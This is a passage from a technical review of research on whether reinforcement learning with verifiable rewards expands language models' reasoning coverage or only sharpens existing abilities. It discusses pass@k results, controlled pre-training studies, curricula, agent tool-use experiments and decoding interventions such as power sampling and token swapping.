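| Rollouts per prompt | Extra steps | Hours | Maths | Code | Reasoning Gym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
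| – | 0 | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 | 535 | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 | 107 | 98 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| 512 | 191 | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |
| 512 | 419 | 394 | 63.7 | 56.6 | 63.4 |

So the plateau at 3,000 steps was partly due to the recipe. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to broader exploration, but they also used eight times as many rollouts per step, 65,536 instead of 8,192. Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches helped, while group size made little difference when the total number of rollouts was fixed. A run with 16 rollouts on each of 4,096 prompts would keep the total at 65,536 and separate the effect of broader exploration from that of a larger batch.

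The theory also provides little information about very rare solutions. There are far more possible complete answers than possible tokens, and even a group of 512 rollouts has a 95% chance of missing a solution that each rollout produces with probability 0.0001. The published gains are in average scores, so they don't show whether coverage grew.

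## Controlled experiments on unfamiliar problems

Most developers do not publish their pre-training data, so outsiders who test public models such as ProRL don't know which problems and methods the base model has already seen. Extra attempts at each problem can't remove this uncertainty. A model that solves a new kind of problem after reinforcement learning may have seen similar solutions in pre-training, and if coverage doesn't grow, the base model may already have known everything the test required. Some researchers have therefore pre-trained small models on data they generated themselves, and others have invented problems that no existing text describes.

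### Pre-training on known data

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems. A program generated each problem by building a network of quantities linked by arithmetic and turning it into a story about a zoo, schools or a film festival. A simple problem might be to find the total number of elephants and lions, given the number of elephants and the fact that there are three times as many lions. This takes two operations. The pre-training problems took 2 to 10 operations, so longer problems were new to the model.

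The researchers then trained copies of this model with GRPO, each on about 200,000 problems from one range of difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate quantity and the final number were right, which made lucky guesses very unlikely. The table shows the results of training on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

| Operations | In pre-training | Base model's pass@128 | Pass@128 after training |
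| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 10 | yes | near 100% | no improvement |
| 11 to 14 | no | above zero | higher |
| 15 to 20 | no | near zero | higher |

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points. Training on 7 to 10 or 17 to 20 operations was much less effective, and the reward soon stopped rising. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds real ability only when pre-training has left room for improvement and the training problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but succeeds in a few of many attempts.

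The lack of improvement on familiar problems is partly a ceiling effect, because a pass@128 near 100% has little room to rise. The gain on problems with 11 to 14 operations could come from sharpening. For example, a base model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has a pass@128 of 32%. If training raises its success rate to 2%, pass@128 rises to 92%, although the model may only be giving the same correct answers more often. The gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations is better evidence of new ability, because the base model almost never solved them and neither pre-training nor reinforcement learning had included any that long.

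Another experiment varied how much of the pre-training data covered one of the story subjects. Pre-training included zoo problems with up to 20 operations, but school problems with only two. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of both kinds, at all lengths. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the model did not learn to solve the longer ones. With 1%, it learned to solve them even at 20 operations. One percent of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million, so the model needed a fair amount of pre-training on the basics before a pass-or-fail reward could teach it to combine them.

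Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, an extra stage of next-token prediction on problems close to those used later in reinforcement learning. For a fixed amount of compute, using most of it for mid-training and a little for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using most of it for reinforcement learning worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations. With the larger compute budgets, reinforcement learning without any mid-training gave the highest pass@128 on these hardest problems, so imitation alone doesn't explain the gain.

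### Why studies of the same method disagree

The two conditions explain much of the disagreement about RLVR. Yue and colleagues tested maths and code, which pre-training covers heavily, and found sharpening. Studies that report new abilities mostly used artificial tasks that the base model had hardly seen.

The explanation has gaps, though. In the controlled study, coverage of familiar problems did not improve, whereas Yue and colleagues often saw it fall. Room for improvement isn't enough, since ProRL solved fewer than 10% of the MATH-Beyond problems that its starting model had failed. Those problems may have been beyond the edge of competence, but any failure can be explained that way afterward. Researchers can use the condition to make predictions only if they measure the base model's success rate before training, as Zhang and colleagues did.

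A synthetic task also can't show whether the same conditions hold for real research problems. Longer chains of addition and multiplication use only familiar steps, but a mathematical proof may need an idea that doesn't appear in any easier problem. The controlled model is tiny, with a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens, and its pre-training data has a sharp boundary at 10 operations. Text from the internet has no such boundary, so it is hard to say which problems are new to a large model.

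### Working up to unsolved problems

When a problem is too hard for a model to solve, every rollout in the group fails and the group gives no reward gradient. Training on easier problems can still improve the model's results on harder ones. In the controlled study, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved results on problems with 15 to 20. A curriculum uses this effect by moving to harder problems as the model improves.

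In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a small number of worked solutions to such a curriculum. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds on some of DAPO's maths problems. At the start of each round, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to measure how many attempts the model needed. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the current model solved only after many attempts or not at all, and the model learned to imitate them. Finally, the researchers ran GRPO on a set of hard problems that included enough solvable ones to produce a gradient.

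The table shows pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The effect of ordinary RLVR ranged from a loss of 15 points with Llama to a gain of 14 with Qwen3-8B.

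Counting each model separately, the models failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts before training. After the curriculum, they solved 226 of these and failed 38 that they had solved before, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the gain. However, the counts don't quite match the scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, pass@256 implies 53 unsolved problems before training, but the paper reports 86. The paper also gives two pass@1 scores for the curriculum version of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, 63.9% and 46.1%.

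Cai and colleagues calculate that after 256 failures on a problem, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a group of eight rollouts would contain a success 9% of the time, so some of these problems could have provided a signal without a teacher.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. The DeepSeek model had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, yet it scored 0% on first attempts at AIME 2024 and only 16.7% with 256 attempts. A length limit may have cut off its answers. If so, some of the gain could come from learning to finish within the limit.

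The study shows that a small amount of help can extend coverage, but it does not show that reinforcement learning produced the new solutions on its own. Each model imitated between 60 and 103 teacher solutions over the three rounds and may have learned a better way to solve problems from them. Training one copy only on the teacher's solutions and another on the curriculum without them would separate the two effects.

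### A puzzle language no model had seen

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) got past the barrier without worked solutions. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for the machines and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in this form.

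In one family of puzzles, the machine must accept tapes that contain a given colour pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress on the 742 training puzzles.

The researchers therefore began with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. The model improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test. They then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. The success rate then rose suddenly, and the trained model eventually solved all the test puzzles.

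Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for a sudden improvement after a long period with little progress, and say that the model discovered the key strategy at that moment. But a sudden rise doesn't require a sudden discovery. Let $\Delta$ again be the average score of correct answers minus the average score of incorrect ones. If it stays constant and training follows the plain policy gradient, the success rate grows at a speed proportional to

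$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p\|^2 = p^2(1-p)^2\,\|\Delta\|^2.$$

A model that starts with a 0.1% success rate would spend about 90% of its time to reach 50% at rates below 1%. So the model may already have been writing a few correct programs after the partial-credit stage, and the pass-or-fail reward then made them common. With 768 rollouts per step, a success rate of 0.1% gives less than one correct program per step on average.

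Going from no successes in 12,800 attempts to solving every puzzle is much stronger evidence of new ability than the small gains on public maths tests. But the ideas weren't necessarily new to the model, because solving the puzzles resembles constructing finite automata (simple machines that read one symbol at a time), a standard topic in computer science. Training may have taught the model to apply a known idea in an unfamiliar language.

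DELTA also tests how far such learning carries over, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. Trained models handled harder versions of familiar tasks and some new combinations, such as a rotating ball inside a rotating box. They did poorly on problems that required a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position from which the ball repeats the same path forever.

### Combining known skills

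A model can also learn something new by combining skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with functions that change strings of letters. One function might reverse a string and another double each letter, so applying both to "abc" gives "ccbbaa". The researchers first taught a model the individual functions by next-token training, then trained it on simple combinations with reinforcement learning.

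The model learned to solve new combinations of functions, including some with more functions than any it was trained on during reinforcement learning. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. The ability to combine functions also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations.

The choice of training problems mattered as much as the method. Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions improved the model's performance on those functions but did not teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same in maths, where trained models often scored above 69% on individual skills but usually failed problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks works better because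 it also improves the individual skills.

Even with the right training problems, a model may need to imitate example solutions before reinforcement learning helps. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If the model had already imitated solutions to two-part chains, reinforcement learning taught it to solve chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately.

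The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The edge-of-competence condition could explain the difference, because this model was trained directly on chains of three to five parts. If it almost never completed one, the pass-or-fail reward gave it almost nothing to learn from. Training it on two-part chains first would test this explanation.

New combinations can also differ in difficulty even if they have the same number of steps. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with unfamiliar structures. It learned expressions that split the work evenly, such as $(a+b)\times(c+d)$, before deeply nested ones such as $a+(b\times(c-d))$,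 which remained unreliable.

### Unusual language as a sign of novelty

During RLVR, a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, sometimes becomes hard to read. Words take on odd meanings and sentences become ungrammatical. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, suggest that this happens when a model can't solve a task with its existing behaviour and has to find new behaviour that works.

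They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using DAPO and imitation of human-written solutions in separate runs, with five random seeds each. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they showed part of it, without the question, to three other language models and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to.

The base models often continued after their answer with new questions. The reward counted only the last answer, so a model could increase its reward a lot just by learning to stop after answering. Qwen's first or last answer was correct in 61% of cases before training, and its accuracy after RLVR was 79%. About two thirds of its improvement came from stopping in time. Llama and Gemma rarely gave a correct answer at any point, so they had to improve their reasoning.

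| Model | First or last answer correct before training | Accuracy after RLVR | Readability, RLVR minus imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.01 |

The last column gives the area between the two readability curves, compared at training checkpoints of similar accuracy. RLVR made reasoning less readable than imitation did in Llama and Gemma, but not in Qwen, which mainly sharpened its existing abilities.

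Copies of Llama and Gemma trained with different seeds were also worse at following each other's reasoning after RLVR than after imitation. This makes sense if the reward checks only the final answer, since several ways of writing can earn the same reward and chance decides which one each copy learns.

Unusual language might therefore be a sign that training has gone beyond sharpening, but the evidence is limited to three models, which differ in many ways besides their initial accuracy. Sullivan and Koller also didn't measure pass@k, so the behaviour they call novel may have been rare rather than absent in the base model.

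They also prove that limiting language drift limits the highest possible reward, and warn that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning as models improve. The theorem doesn't establish that reasoning has to become less readable, because it also counts changes to the final answer as drift. A model drifts by this definition even if its reasoning stays ordinary and it only becomes much more certain of the correct answer. They acknowledge this, but argue that if reasoning stayed ordinary on problems people can't solve, correct answers would follow reasoning that is wrong when read in the ordinary way.

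### Open mathematical problems

Frontier models have produced results that could not have been in their training data. Sullivan and Koller cite the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. A correct solution to an open problem is new to mathematics, a higher standard than being new to a 4-billion-parameter model.

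A model's success on an unfamiliar problem doesn't show which training stage made the solution possible. The methods may have come from pre-training, and reinforcement learning may have taught the model to combine them or only to use them more reliably. Many attempts, long reasoning and outside tools can also contribute. To separate these causes, one would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts, and check its answers just as carefully.

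## Tool-using agents tested with two budgets

An agent, meaning a model that calls tools and reads the results, gets new information while it works, which changes what repeated attempts can achieve. For example, to answer "What is the nationality of the director of film X?", the agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. With only one search per attempt, it can't look up both facts, however many times it starts again.

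In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) set two budgets, the number of attempts $k$ and the number of rounds $T$ in which the agent may use a tool during each attempt. PASS@$(k,T)$ is pass@k computed from attempts with at most $T$ rounds each. If an agent always fails a question with one search but succeeds half the time with two, its PASS@$(k,1)$ is zero for every $k$, while its PASS@$(4,2)$ is 94%. Pass@k with a single fixed limit on rounds can't show whether a failing agent needed another attempt or another search.

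### Three kinds of problem

Zhai and colleagues took most of their problems from HotPotQA, a collection of questions that each draw on two paragraphs. Bridge questions, like the one about the director, need one search after another. Comparison questions name both things to look up, so neither search depends on the other. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, eight of them distractors, and a search returns the paragraph that best matches the query. As a control, they used problems from MATH-500 without any tool. There were 100 test problems of each kind.

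The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 1,000 steps on 200 other HotPotQA questions. They sampled eight rollouts per question, with up to five rounds each, and gave a reward of 1 for an exactly matching answer. They trained another copy to imitate one worked example for each of the same questions. For each limit on rounds, they sampled 64 attempts per test problem from each model at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows the percentage of questions solved with up to five rounds.

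| Attempts | Bridge: base | Bridge: GRPO | Bridge: imitation | Comparison: base | Comparison: GRPO | Comparison: imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36.3 | 33.5 | 27.4 | 18.6 | 27.8 | 39.8 |
| 4 | 53.5 | 54.1 | 48.9 | 43.4 | 60.3 | 67.9 |
| 16 | 67.5 | 69.0 | 64.1 | 69.0 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| 64 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 73.0 | 82.0 | 86.0 | 85.0 |

On bridge questions, the GRPO model starts behind the base model but finishes four points ahead as the number of attempts grows. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in maths, where base models caught up with more attempts. On comparison questions, the GRPO model's lead shrinks from 17 points at four attempts to 4 points at 64, as one would expect from sharpening. On MATH-500, both models solved 84 problems within 64 attempts.

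The base model's lower accuracy when allowed more rounds explains much of the gap on comparison questions. With at most two rounds, it answered 31.6% correctly on a single attempt, slightly more than the GRPO model's 29.9%, but with five rounds its score fell to 18.6%. Zhai and colleagues prove that PASS@$(k,T)$ can't fall as $T$ grows, but the proof assumes that an agent that would answer correctly after two rounds would still do so if allowed more. The base model also solved only 6% of comparison questions in 64 attempts without searching, although such questions often name both possible answers. It probably failed to give a usable answer in most of those attempts, so some of the later gain may come from learning when and how to answer.

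Bridge questions needed fewer searches than their design assumes. The base model solved 67% of them within 64 attempts when allowed one search per attempt, and 77% when allowed five rounds. It may have known or guessed the missing fact. Most of these questions therefore don't test whether an agent can chain searches.

### A lead of four questions

The GRPO model solved five bridge questions that the base model failed, and failed one that the base model solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. Results on the maths control fluctuated similarly, although neither the GRPO model nor the imitation model had trained on maths. The GRPO model gained three problems and lost three, while the imitation model gained five and lost none. After 850 of the 1,000 training steps, the GRPO model solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the base model.

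Zhai and colleagues argue that sampling noise can't explain the split. They simulated repeated tests by drawing 64 new results per question from each model's observed success rate on that question. But a question that the base model failed 64 times has an observed rate of zero, so it stays unsolved in every simulation, even though the base model might solve it in another 64 attempts. The simulated number of solved questions can therefore fall below the measured number but never exceed it, and the 95% range for the GRPO model, 74 to 80, doesn't include the measured 81.

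The GRPO model's lead at 64 attempts could also come from more varied sampling. It did slightly worse than the base model with one attempt and better with 64, and raising the sampling temperature has the same effect. Its searches were also more varied, averaging 45.5 different search sequences in 64 attempts, against 40.1 for the base model. Testing the base model at several temperatures would show whether it can match the GRPO model without training. The researchers used only one temperature and list this test among the most important next steps.

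The evidence that GRPO preserved coverage better than imitation did is stronger. Of the ten bridge questions that only one of the two models solved, the GRPO model solved nine. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The imitation model's searches were also much less varied, averaging 14.7 different sequences per question.

### Searching or using the results?

According to Zhai and colleagues, training shifts probability towards strategies the base model already has, favouring those whose later reasoning leads to a correct answer. They attribute most of the improvement to how the model uses retrieved information rather than to what it searches for.

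They measured how well the base model predicted the GRPO model's successful attempts. Perplexity was 2.07 for the search queries and 3.08 for the reasoning, which they take as a sign that the reasoning had changed more. But reasoning may be harder to predict than a short query even without training, and they did not measure the base model's own attempts for comparison. The ratio was almost the same for the imitation model's attempts (2.73 and 3.93), even though imitation had replaced nearly all of the base model's search sequences.

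In another test, they took the searches and results from one model's successful attempts and asked either model for the final answer.

| Source of the searches | Base model answers | GRPO model answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10 of 77 correct | 11 of 77 correct |
| GRPO model | 12 of 81 correct | 12 of 81 correct |

Changing the model that answers adds one correct answer or none. The paper's discussion describes a slight tilt towards better searching, contrary to its abstract, but the differences are too small to support either view. Accuracy was also very low on search results that had already led to a correct answer, probably because the prompt left out the usual step-by-step reasoning.

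The five newly solved questions give better support. In each case, the base model found a useful first paragraph but then repeated the question, searched too narrowly or picked the wrong name. The GRPO model copied the right name from the paragraph and searched for it. In a task like this, using the first result well largely means choosing the right second search, so the two explanations overlap.

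### New ability or longer sharpening

Zhai and colleagues describe the change as both a reweighting of existing strategies and a new capability. Their formal definition counts a problem as within a model's capability if the model would solve it at least once in unlimited attempts. But softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so with plain sampling any model would eventually write every answer that fits within its length limit. By this definition, training could never expand a model's capability. Models can differ only in what they solve within a stated number of attempts.

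By that measure, sharpening alone can expand coverage if a task has many steps. If a base model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, it completes the task in 0.1% of attempts and has a 6% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 80%, the model completes the task in 11% of attempts and almost certainly succeeds within 64. On a one-step task, the same improvement would leave pass@64 near 100%. For someone deploying the agent, finishing a task that was practically out of reach is a new capability. But the model has learned no new step, so the gain doesn't show that reinforcement learning discovered a new method.

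Length can't be the whole explanation, because maths answers have many steps too. Feedback from tools may also matter. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports that average accuracy and pass@k rose together, by over 10% on AIME 2024 and 2025, in models that used tools for maths problems.

### More tasks and fewer rounds

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested the idea more widely by training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO, PPO and GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps. The trained models stayed ahead of their base models with up to 128 attempts. This is much better evidence of wider coverage than a lead of four questions, although 128 attempts may be too few, since ProRL's base model sometimes needed thousands to catch up.

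The advantage disappeared when the agents had few rounds. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the 8-billion-parameter model solved within eight attempts, before and after GRPO.

| Task | Base, quarter of the rounds | GRPO, quarter of the rounds | Base, all rounds | GRPO, all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrozenLake (finding a path on a grid) | 34.0 | 31.9 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| Programming with test feedback | 42.8 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
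| Calling software functions | 4.8 | 3.8 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| Database queries | 29.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

A model can still solve the programming tasks with fewer rounds, because it can submit a correct program in the first one. To find out what training had changed, Zhu and colleagues gave the 4-billion-parameter base and GRPO models the same partly completed tasks. The GRPO model chose a better next action than the base model in only 46.8% of programming cases and 42.8% of FrozenLake cases. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it did better in 67.3% and 65.7%, respectively. Training had mainly improved the model's ability to recover from errors, which takes extra rounds.

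This weakness isn't inherent to reinforcement learning. When the researchers varied the number of rounds during training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.5% on programming with a quarter of the rounds, up from 31.5% and above the base model. Its score with all rounds stayed about the same.

On command-line tasks, Zhu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the base and trained models gave to successful attempts. The base model found the trained model's individual actions almost as likely as its own. But the log-probability of a whole attempt was about 228 higher under the trained model than under the base model, a factor of $e^{228}$ in probability. They suggest that training makes the model better at combining plausible actions into long sequences. The results for single actions and whole attempts aren't directly comparable, because only the latter include the reasoning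 text. The factor also applies only to the exact text measured, so the base model might still succeed with different wording.

The base model's successes are more informative. Across all of the base model's attempts, the trained model's average log-probability can't be higher than the base model's, because KL divergence can't be negative. But on the successful attempts, the trained model's average was higher by 26. Training therefore raised the probability of solutions the base model already produced, so at least part of the gain is sharpening.

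### Moving to another environment

If training teaches agents to use tools in general, it should also help them with unfamiliar tools. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on one of five environments at a time, then tested them on all five. The environments were online shopping (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average score over eight attempts, as a percentage.

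| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

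The 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 41 points on the environment used for training, but only 3.4 on the others. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3 points, respectively. Most of what the models learned was therefore specific to the training environment.

Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18 points. In the example that Xi and colleagues examined, the base model pasted the whole instruction into the search bar, while the trained model searched for the key details. The improvement in this example clearly came partly from choosing what to search for.

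Training the larger model on BabyAI lowered its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on BabyAI's list of available actions. That can't be the full explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. Training on several environments in turn avoided much of the problem. A model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft and still scored 86.3 on WebShop.

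In preliminary runs at Meta, however, Liu, Guan and colleagues (*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, 2026) found that scores on other environments fell as training progressed. Adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to the agent's observations during training consistently improved transfer.

Their results also depended heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a success rate near zero on both WebShop and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Twenty steps of reinforcement learning raised its WebShop score to 34.4%, but its SciWorld score stayed near zero even after extensive training unless it had first learned to imitate expert solutions. Zhai and colleagues' base model could already answer 36% of bridge questions on its first attempt, so their experiment doesn't test whether reinforcement learning can teach tool use to a model that almost never succeeds.

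## Swapping tokens between the base and the trained model

Pass@k counts the problems a model solves but doesn't show which of its choices reinforcement learning changed. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for those choices by giving a base model small parts of the trained model's behaviour while it wrote its answer. They measured how much of the accuracy gain each part recovered.

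The experiment compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a copy trained with GRPO on DAPO's maths problems, excluding any that also appear in AIME 2022 or 2023. Both models generated 16 answers to each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The trained model's answers almost always open with "Alright, I have this problem", are twice as long as the base model's, and contain the word "Wait" 5.7 times on average, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Any of these changes could cause the gain or merely accompany it.

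### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's likely answers even likelier, one should be able to get the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a method called power sampling. It draws answers from the base model's distribution $p$ raised to a power:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}.$$

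With $\alpha = 4$, the best value found, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method needs no verifier.

Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose one answer begins with token A and has probability 0.4, and two others begin with token B and have probability 0.3 each. Power sampling with $\alpha = 4$ raises the first answer's probability to 61%. A temperature of 1/4 lowers it to 16%, because the first token is A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, and sharpening favors B. Power sampling is therefore less likely to choose a probable first token that leads only to individually unlikely answers.

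Nobody can compute the sum in the denominator, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two probabilities. It takes a complete answer $y$, picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. If the model writes the new ending at its ordinary temperature, the new answer $y'$ replaces the old one with probability

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{p(y')}{p(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right).$$

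The exponent is $\alpha - 1$ because the model already proposes likely endings more often. With $\alpha = 4$, an answer half as probable as the current one is accepted one time in eight. In practice, Karan and Du write the new endings at a low temperature and adjust the acceptance rule to match. They also build the answer in blocks, with ten rewrites per block. On MATH500, the method takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

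Power sampling raised the MATH500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% that GRPO reached. But sampling at a low temperature alone reached 69.0%, so most of the improvement didn't require power sampling. Power sampling also matched the base model's pass@k at large $k$, while GRPO's pass@k levelled off at a lower value.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on their own models. The table shows pass@1.

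| Test | Model | Most likely token each time | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

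On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% of the smaller model's gain from training. It mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Over eight attempts, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain.

This result counts against the simplest form of the sharpening view, in which training only amplifies whatever outputs are already likely under the base model. Like entropy minimisation, power sampling helps when the model's most likely answer is usually right, as on MATH-500, but not when it is usually wrong, as on AIME. A verified reward can raise the probability of a correct answer even if the model rarely produces it. The AIME result is therefore compatible with a weaker view, that training amplifies the correct answers among those the base model already produces.

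The sampler may have caused part of the failure. With power sampling, the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Zhang and colleagues kept the original 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block but allowed 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072, so each block was much longer. Ten rewrites may have been too few to get close to the intended distribution.

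### Borrowing one token in 25

The study's main intervention is RL-Replace, a decoder, or procedure for choosing each next token. At every step, the base model and the trained model both predict the next token from the text so far. If the same token is most likely under both models, the program samples from the base model. Otherwise, it uses the trained model's most likely token. The chosen token is added to the text, and both models continue from there.

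The decoder took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model. This raised the base model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the decoder recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain in three pairs of models, including one based on Llama.

These answers average 6,200 tokens, so four percent is about 250 tokens from the trained model in each answer. Each of those tokens also changes the text that the base model continues from, and the answers became almost as long as the trained model's. So the result doesn't show that the base model needed only a few hints. A much stronger model could probably raise accuracy by supplying 250 well-placed tokens, even if the base model lacked the ability to solve the problem. Repeating the experiment with a distilled model would show whether such sparse changes are specific to reinforcement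 learning.

The first borrowed token was "Alright" in every answer. To measure its effect, Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with that word and then generate the rest on its own. They also tried a version that detected where the two models disagreed in the same way but used the base model's own most likely token at those points.

| Intervention on the base model | Pass@1 | Share of gain recovered | Pass@16 |
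| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.0 | – | 30.0 |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35% | 35.0 |
| Begin with "Alright, I" | 11.6 | 17% | 35.0 |
| "Alright", then the base model's first choice at disagreements | 14.7 | 51% | 36.7 |
| The trained model's first choice at disagreements | 18.4 | 91% | 43.3 |
| Trained model, for comparison | 19.3 | 100% | 40.0 |

Taking the most likely token instead of a random one could itself improve accuracy at uncertain points, but the fourth row shows that this added only 1.5 points to the effect of the opening. Using the trained model's choices added 5.2 points, so most of the later benefit depends on which tokens the trained model selects.

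The 35% figure for a single word is less certain. Adding "I" halved the effect, and the base model's score varied by about two points between repeated runs. In 43% of answers, "Alright" replaced the word "Assistant", a leftover from the chat format. Some of the gain may therefore come from getting the base model to start on the problem properly, and another opening word might do that equally well.

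Other models respond more strongly to their first words. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens, such as "Alright" and a comma for Qwen3-14B, can bring a base model close to the accuracy of its trained counterpart. The effect seems to come from associations in the training data, because replacing an existing cue in that data with an arbitrary token made the new token trigger reasoning too.

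### Why inserting "Wait" doesn't work

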